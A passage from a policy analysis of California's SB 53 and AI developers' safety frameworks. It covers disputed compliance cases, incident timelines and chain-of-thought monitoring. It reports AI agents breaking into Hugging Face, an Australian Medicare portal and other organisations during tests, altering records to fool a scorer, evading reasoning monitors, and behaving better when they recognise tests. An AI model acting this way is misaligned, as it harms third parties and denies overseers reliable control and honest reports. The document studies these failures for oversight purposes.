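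OpenAI replied that it did not need the extra safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

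Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher says that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could hardly rule out autonomy.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances for sabotage. But it published this interpretation in the safety report for the model that benefited from it. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently, because it assumed the model had dangerous cyber abilities when it could not show this, but assumed the model lacked autonomy when it could not measure autonomy reliably.

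A court might find the case difficult, because judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it but are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not settle it, because the exemption covers a developer's statements about its compliance and not the separate duty to comply. The question came up again in July 2026, when experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place for large-scale internal use.

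Google faces a similar complaint about which model its tests covered. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later mentioned additional, unspecified safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project plausibly infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but Google has not confirmed this.

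### Leaving out the conclusion

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its official framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6, a preview of that model, and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a risk tier in any category.

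OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document shows how its practices fit the legal requirements. OpenAI did not deny in this reply that the tiers are missing.

OpenAI's framework supports a better defence than the one its spokesperson gave. The company commits to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and to publishing "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. It does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it also says that it reviews the tiers in each category before it accepts the remaining risk. If it followed that process for Astra, it had a view of the model's tiers and did not publish it.

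How much the omission matters depends on the category. For cyberattacks, readers can work out the tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" under the older framework because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The new framework defines Tier 3, its highest, in very similar terms. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI could not have assigned a tier because the new framework does not define any.

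The allegation is strongest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. A Tier 2 model can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were told to try. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

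OpenAI therefore published evidence about the danger, some of it unflattering, but did not say which tier the evidence put Astra in. It can fairly reply that the loss-of-control tiers are mostly "exploratory", as the framework says. Even so, readers would have learned more if OpenAI had said that it could not yet assign a tier and explained why.

### Promising less in the legal document

OpenAI's framework does not list safeguards for each tier, although Forlini reports that OpenAI has committed to different ones for each. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and it decides what both terms mean. It also says that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. Publishing Astra's tiers would have informed the public but would not have obliged OpenAI to do anything in particular.

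Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. For years the company's main safety document was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised that if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would introduce a certain safeguard or pause. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where breaking one would not in itself violate SB 53's duty to comply.

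Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. A developer that faces a penalty for every broken promise will be careful about what it promises, and its lawyers will probably remove anything experimental. A separate voluntary policy lets researchers try stricter rules that may turn out to be unworkable. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and can go beyond what the law requires.

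A drawback of SB 53's duty to comply is that it gives developers a reason to promise less, so the law may enforce only the promises a company was sure it could keep. Readers can also easily be misled, because the more impressive document is less binding.

However, frameworks were thin before the law existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company could therefore follow a typical framework fully and still do little of what a nuclear operator would consider normal. The low scores do not prove bad faith, because industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades longer to develop their methods.

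### Changing the promise

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause. Two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic made the change openly, so this was not gaming in the sense of hiding something. But a promise offers little protection when it is needed if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep.

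Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on, so the people who decided whether a model had crossed it worked for a company with a strong interest in finding that it had not. This pressure matters for any law with thresholds. Karnofsky does not believe that it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

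If he is right, severe consequences can tempt developers to measure their models less honestly. Removing the pause would reduce that temptation, but it would also remove much of the reason to measure the models at all. Lawmakers could keep the pause and have the models measured by someone who does not lose money when they fail.

SB 53 would not have prevented the revision, because a developer may weaken even the framework the law requires if it publishes the change with a justification. Anthropic had put the pause in its voluntary policy, so the law did not require it to publish or justify the change.

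### Aiming at the number

xAI set itself an unusually clear limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it believes to be false when a prompt pushes it to. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own. The objection is sound, and an exception for coding models would have been more convincing if xAI had announced it before one failed the test. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this release could not have violated it.

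xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it can only be "just below the threshold", as she also writes, if it is the share of lies. A single score near a limit does not show that xAI aimed for it. It could be a coincidence, or the result of a real effort to make the model more honest.

A single published limit is easy to exploit. Suppose the limit is 50%, a model's true rate of lying is 52%, and the test has 1,000 questions. The model has about a 10% chance of scoring below the limit by luck. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions, each with a fresh set of questions, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can release that version and truthfully report its score, even though it is no more honest than the others.

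The limit is also lenient. A model that lies 49% of the time under pressure can pass, and a reader who sees only that it passed may wrongly assume it is honest.

### What is alleged and what is settled

| Case | What critics allege | What the company has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI released it without promised safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity and called its own wording ambiguous, but denies a breach |
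| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI assigned no risk tiers under its legal framework | OpenAI assessed them under its older framework and says it complies with the law |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic kept its detailed promises out of the legally binding document | Anthropic published separate voluntary and legal documents |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Commitments give way when they become expensive | Anthropic dropped the pause and cited competition |
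| xAI and MASK | xAI broke its own limit, then released a model just inside it | xAI said the limit did not apply to its coding model |

By the start of December 2026, no court or regulator in California was publicly known to have ruled on these allegations. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. On 30 September, the office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance more broadly.

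California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack comes closest to testing the issue. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how strictly it controlled its experiments. The laws named at the head of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, so a judge could decide the case without interpreting a framework under SB 53. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misbehaviour by its models.

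### Pollution on unwatched days

AI disclosure laws are too new to show how companies respond to them over many years. Older fields offer better data on two ways of making performance look better than it is.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied American cities that measured particles in the air on only one day in six, on a schedule the federal government publishes in advance. Satellite readings, which also cover the other days, showed about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. Differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle moves through every day of the week. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution when it would be measured.

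The 1.6% gap means that the official average understated the true one by only about 1.3%. That was enough to bring a city barely over the legal limit under it, but not enough to hide heavy pollution. The known schedule made the measurements less accurate, but they were still useful.

AI developers could probably produce a larger gap than a city could, because a city has to persuade many factories and drivers to change what they do, while a developer can assign extra staff to review alerts during the week an inspector visits. Under SB 53, the main public tests are due when a developer releases a model, and the developer chooses the release date.

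### Surgeons who chose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery so that patients could avoid bad hospitals and surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out, so they can lower their published death rates by declining the riskiest patients.

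In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2003) looked for this in the records of elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in the two states with those in states without report cards. They followed all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

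After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than they would otherwise have been, which suggests that surgeons were selecting healthier patients. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by less than one percentage point. One clear benefit was that very ill patients became more likely to reach the hospitals best equipped to treat them. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

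Anyone who looked only at death rates among surgical patients could have missed this, because the figures left out the patients whom surgeons turned away. A developer can similarly run twelve tests and publish only the eight that went well, or release its safer models and keep a riskier one for internal use, where SB 53 requires no public report. Each published result could be accurate while the company as a whole became more dangerous.

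The comparison is limited because a surgeon turns away a patient who needs help, while a developer that holds back a dangerous model may be doing what the public wants. Selection is harmful in AI only if the developer keeps using the model without adequate safeguards, or if readers mistake the published tests for the complete set.

### Whether getting caught proves that disclosure works

Defenders of disclosure can point out that outsiders discovered the AI cases by reading what the companies had published. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's system cards with its frameworks, and xAI had published both its limit and the score showing it had broken that limit. Without those documents, nobody could have made these accusations. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than that a company choose a plan, describe it honestly and not violate it.

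A few companies' voluntary disclosures are strong evidence that disclosure can be useful. They gave a small nonprofit enough material to identify several apparent breaches, and they forced OpenAI to explain its reasoning.

But the cases that get caught are not a fair sample, because a reader can spot a contradiction only if the company made a specific promise and then published something inconsistent with it. xAI was caught because it had committed to a number. If it had promised only to "take honesty seriously", the same 71.9% would not have contradicted the promise. Public criticism therefore falls hardest on companies that are precise, and may encourage them to be vague. OpenAI's newer framework, which includes the qualifier "where appropriate and practicable", came three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A cautious lawyer would have recommended that wording, but the dispute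 may have had nothing to do with it, since OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy both California and the EU.

Reading a company's documents also reveals little about conduct the company leaves out of them. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If that is true, no one could have learned it by comparing a system card with a framework. Even the state's subpoenas allegedly produced "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

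### Rules that are harder to game

A fixed form would have helped most with Astra. For every model, the developer would have to report the risk tier in each category, the tests it ran, whether the safeguards were on, and which version it tested. It could write "not assessed" only if it gave a reason. To address the surgeons' problem, the form would list every relevant test the developer started and every model above a certain capability, including those it decided not to release. METR has already written a model safety framework with the same four risk categories as OpenAI's. Under it, a developer assigns tiers, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reassesses it after adding safeguards. A form makes gaps obvious, but the entries can still be false or based on easy tests.

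The form could also require a developer to announce any new interpretation or weaker promise before it knows how its next model performs. OpenAI would then have had to explain the autonomy condition before testing GPT-5.3-Codex. The requirement would not stop a company from weakening its promises early, as Anthropic did when it dropped the pause for future models.

Developers find it harder to game several measures of the same danger than one. If xAI had to pass three different honesty tests, one of them with questions it had never seen, it would be much less likely to find a version of its model that passed by luck. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, the model will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. The regulator needs to decide in advance how many failures count against a model, or the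 developer will explain away each one afterwards.

Checking at unpredictable times deals with the problem Zou found and need not cost more. Suppose a developer neglects its safeguards on ten days. An inspector who checks every sixth day on a published schedule may find nothing, because the developer can avoid those days. If each day instead has a one-in-six chance of an unannounced check, the inspector has about an 84% chance of catching at least one of the ten. This doesn't require surprise visits. The inspector can pick dates from the previous month and ask for the logs, provided that the developer registered fingerprints of them at the time. Random timing does not help if the developer never recorded the misconduct, or if a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use.

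Of these measures, only outside checks could settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before release. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to do this. A regulator or appointed auditor could give a binding answer within a few days to a question such as "does this safeguard apply to this model?" Embedded evaluators could also compare a published account with the company's internal records. But if a developer's framework contains no real commitments, outsiders who check the developer against it will find that the developer complies.

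## Whether cheap monitoring reaches the dangerous conduct

A developer can answer every question honestly and still leave outsiders unaware of a danger. The law may not require disclosures about the dangerous model, or the developer may not know what its agents have done. Both happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission.

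### Risks before release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to others. One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, according to the company's *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), so the law would never have required a public report on it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the accident to a plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

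Some internal risks have no outside victim. According to Transformer, the share of OpenAI's computing power spent on writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. A model doing that work could alter experimental results or steer researchers away from a problem, and the damage would carry over to the next model. An employee could also misuse a version without safeguards. These are possibilities, not reported events, but no customer or neighbour would notice if they occurred.

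SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both make developers report on internal use, but neither specifies which facts to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. The list applies to any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model.

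| Subject | What developers would report | Main risks of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing they use | Competitors learn of a new model early, or speed up their own research in response |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Competitors copy working methods, and light supervision attracts criticism |
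| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards apply, how staff have tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Managers look less closely for problems they would have to report, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a competitor's |

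For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. That protects trade secrets, but they acknowledge that it does little to prevent embarrassment, because the regulator may be the reader a company fears most. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. They give priority to four questions: which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, which safeguards apply, and how much of the training process people still review.

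The share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews is probably the most useful of these measures for cheap monitoring. If it fell from 80% in March to 20% in September, outsiders would know that people were losing oversight of the work, while competitors would learn almost nothing. An inspector could also check the figure against a sample of the company's records.

The summer's incidents show a gap in the list, which covers models at work but not models being tested. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test, and OpenAI described the task that led an agent into an Australian government website as an internal evaluation. A company could describe all its research assistants in detail without mentioning how it contains a model during a test. A reporting duty would need to cover training and testing explicitly.

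Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little reason to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is less reassuring for internal models than for public ones, because the evidence that would contradict the record also stays inside the company. A developer may also be sincerely wrong. The paper describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A questionnaire could not have revealed them, because Anthropic could only have reported weaknesses it already knew about.

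### Why testing the finished model is not enough

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published by the evaluator Apollo Research in September 2026, argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is clearly right about the prototype, which had no release version to test. It is less obvious for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack but was released by OpenAI.

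Even for Sol, the version on sale may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in a research setting. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. If a model misbehaved in 5% of runs in the research setting and 0.05% in the consumer one, an outside tester who ran the consumer version 300 times would have only about a 14% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.

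Apollo concludes that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it does this kind of work. A cheaper measure might have stopped this attack. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Enforcing a rule that developers keep such monitoring on during tests would require an inspector to check the logs, but not a permanent team.

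Cheap monitoring can show that a safeguard was off, but finding out why the agents took advantage of that requires much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed.

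### How long each incident stayed hidden

The table shows how quickly news of four sets of incidents reached the developer and then the outside world.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When a government or the public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
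| OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September for the agency, 23 September for the public | OpenAI, in a review after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | No date reported | By late September | Not reported |

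The Hugging Face dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told the police and the public about the attack before it knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

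OpenAI had chances to notice the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals before the attack, and Forlini reports that the activity leading up to it began in May. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the missed signals depends largely on OpenAI.

The Australian portal publishes statistics about the country's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's statement and the Guardian's reporting.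 The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that officials checked once a day, and the agency took another five days to tell the national cybersecurity centre. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only the weekend before he announced it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

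The dates of Anthropic's tests and disclosure come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mowshowitz explains in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI's case became public. The evidence on Google consists of only two sentences from the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. They describe a model entering three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, which closely resembles Anthropic's case.

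Axios reports that Meta also disclosed a break-in during testing. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* describes two more incidents that outside testing firms identified. One testing firm, Irregular, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that an incident it investigated involved several of its customers, and that it timed its public statement to let the parties complete their own disclosures. Developers that use the same contractor can therefore have the same weakness, and the public may not hear about it until all of them are ready to disclose it.

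Hugging Face noticed the intruders within days because it was monitoring its own computers. The other confirmed cases stayed hidden until a developer searched its old records, which it did because a victim elsewhere had raised the alarm. A law could require developers to search their records routinely. Random checks would not be enough because they rarely catch isolated events. Mowshowitz counts 141,006 misconfigured runs at Anthropic, three of which led to a break-in, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of the three. Software that searched every run for signs of contact with an outside system would have been much more likely to find them.

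### Which incidents California would hear about

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The next table shows how they would have applied to OpenAI's two cases if the law had covered both.

| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
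| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because the damage was far below the statute's scale | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but nobody was hurt | No, for the same reason |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No reported deception of OpenAI |

For the second kind, the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack could cause harm on the act's catastrophic scale. Someone could argue that smaller harm from the same sort of attack also counts, but the wording doesn't easily support that reading.

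The fourth kind covers deception meant to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, even if no harm results. Forlini reports that the agents at Hugging Face altered records of their own actions so that the test's automated scorer would accept their answers. If the scorer counts as part of OpenAI's monitoring, this looks like deception of the developer. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI also called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", which helps to show increased risk.

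OpenAI could answer that a scorer marks answers and does not monitor safety, and that agents cheating on an exam are far from a catastrophe. The Next Web reported that the attack triggered no duty to report. The argument that it did is reasonable but uncertain, and the company's own lawyers would be the first to decide, in private. If the duty did apply and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. It had already told the public on 21 July.

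In the Medicare case, the agent got past blocks on the Australian site, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 would not have required a report. Even if an incident were reportable, the report would go to California's disaster-response agency, which the act does not require to tell the owner of the affected computers.

A shorter reporting deadline would have helped only a little, because it would not have started until the company noticed the breach. If OpenAI discovered the breach on about 15 August, 58 of the 84 days before it emailed Australia had already passed. A deadline of 15 days would have brought the email forward by about 11 days, and the 48 hours that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended would have brought it forward by about 24.

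Ziosi and colleagues say that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The two cases suggest that the law could require developers to file a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, even if no one is hurt, and to tell that organisation at the same time. A near miss is often the more valuable warning, because lawmakers can act on it before someone dies. A wider definition would produce more reports, and Ziosi and colleagues say California must decide early how to sort incident information. But even a small office could handle the more than 80 incidents in the attorney general's complaint against OpenAI.

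OpenAI's reporting scheme shows why developers should not set the deadline themselves. On 16 September, six days after it emailed Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. OpenAI puts incidents that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. A short delay makes sense while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but the system's owner needs to know first.

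### Models that recognise tests

Disclosed test results are also becoming harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote that it was facing a test and then decided not to misbehave.

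*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by the head of Apollo Research (Hobbhahn, 2025), reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that had gone through more reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers directly reduced this awareness and decreased when they added to it. This is better evidence than a correlation, since it suggests that the models behaved well partly because they recognised the test.

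The more often a model recognises tests, the more its test results understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is about 1.6%, which is still a useful warning. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, and a reader would think the model ten times safer than it is.

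Apollo met this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release in February 2026. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, quotes Apollo as saying that it found no egregious misalignment, but that the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were not much evidence either way. A developer could truthfully write in a system card that an outside evaluator found nothing seriously wrong, but readers would need Apollo's caveat to know how little the finding showed.

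A model can also mistake real life for a test, and may then take risks it would otherwise avoid. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Mowshowitz writes, the model continued to act against a real company, probably because it had convinced itself that the target was still part of the test.

Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to have deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they can rely on more than its behaviour. At present, though, researchers often learn from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test.

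### Written reasoning as evidence

Software can read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and raise an alert if, for example, an agent plans to hide something. This costs much less than studying the model's internal calculations. It works only while the model needs to write out its reasoning and does so accurately, a property researchers call monitorability.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a November report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects what the three leading developers have said about their newest models. One topic is controllability, which is how well a model can reshape its reasoning when it knows someone is watching.

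| Model | Developer's assessment of monitoring | Model's control over its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | "A substantial decrease" in monitorability, and many more tasks it can do without writing any reasoning | Substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models | Slightly higher than Mythos Preview's with the most effective prompt |
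| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind, October 2026) | Harder than for past models, though the reasoning is still readable and informative | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's for reasoning of the same length |

All three companies report that monitoring has become harder, and these reports are fairly credible because they are bad publicity for the companies. The companies use different tests, so the table does not show which model is easiest to monitor. A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily hide anything. But the monitor that OpenAI says would have caught the Hugging Face agents in July may be less effective on the model OpenAI released in September.

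Davies and Bearman want developers to report five things regularly:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the relevant parts of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed, using several tests
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the actions

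Suppose a company tests its monitoring by planting 100 harmful acts. A monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 60, and one that also reads the model's reasoning catches 90. The better monitor misses ten acts, and reading the reasoning adds 30 percentage points to the catch rate. If that gain fell to five points in the next model, the company would know that reading the reasoning had lost most of its benefit.

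Davies and Bearman consider the full set feasible because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report something on each of the five items. But in their own audit, they found that the companies fully disclosed only the last item and partially disclosed the other four. They chose the five by scoring 21 candidates themselves, and describe the exact rankings as indicative.

Davies and Bearman also warn that developers may optimise the reported measure and neglect the property it is meant to measure. A company could train a model to write tidy, innocent-looking reasoning and earn a better readability score. They cite research suggesting that penalising bad thoughts in the text can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does, in which case the score would improve as the danger grew. A simpler trick would be to inflate the measured gain from reading the reasoning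 by comparing it against a weak monitor that sees only actions.

Their defence is to specify what developers report without naming the test, and to use several measures so that gaming one produces an odd pattern. Using several measures is sound, because a model with very readable reasoning and a high rate of missed harm should make a reader suspicious. But leaving the test unnamed lets the developer choose an easy one, and it conflicts with their own wish for standard scenarios that allow comparison between companies. An outside evaluator could reduce the conflict by choosing the test after the developer has finished training.

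They leave out whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning, which is the fact that would help most in spotting this kind of gaming. Outsiders often cannot verify such facts, and companies treat them as commercial secrets. An embedded evaluator might be able to check this one and report only a yes or no.

### What cheap monitoring sees well, late or not at all

"Cheap" here means published documents, incident reports, quarterly summaries, company records and spot checks, without a permanent team inside the developer.

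| Risk | How well cheap monitoring sees it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Known dangers in a released model | Well | The developer publishes results, and outsiders can test the model themselves |
| A safeguard that staff regularly neglect | Well, if inspectors can see the logs | A few hundred random checks usually reveal a habit |
| A very large training run | Fairly well | Suppliers have records, though compute is a weakening sign of capability |
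| A sharp rise in an internal model's abilities | Late | Confidential summaries usually arrive every three months |
| An agent that breaks into another organisation | Early if the victim notices, otherwise late | Nobody reports an incident that nobody has found |
| A model that behaves well only in tests | Poorly, and perhaps not at all | Honest test results can still be misleading |
| Quiet sabotage of a developer's own research | Hardly at all | There is no outside victim, and the developer may not know |

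The last two matter most to people who fear that humans will lose control of AI, and better paperwork will not reveal them. METR's Frontier Risk Report examined that danger through access inside four companies, which included reading their models' raw reasoning. This method depends on the reasoning remaining truthful.

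## Whether anyone acts on what is revealed

Suppose a developer reports honestly that its newest model can evade the company's monitoring. The report makes people safer only if someone reads it, understands it, has a way to make the company change course, and uses it before the harm occurs. If each of these four steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time.

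Disclosure schemes in other industries offer decades of evidence on these steps.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene and giving them a letter grade to display in the window. Diners could understand the grade at a glance and could eat somewhere else. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

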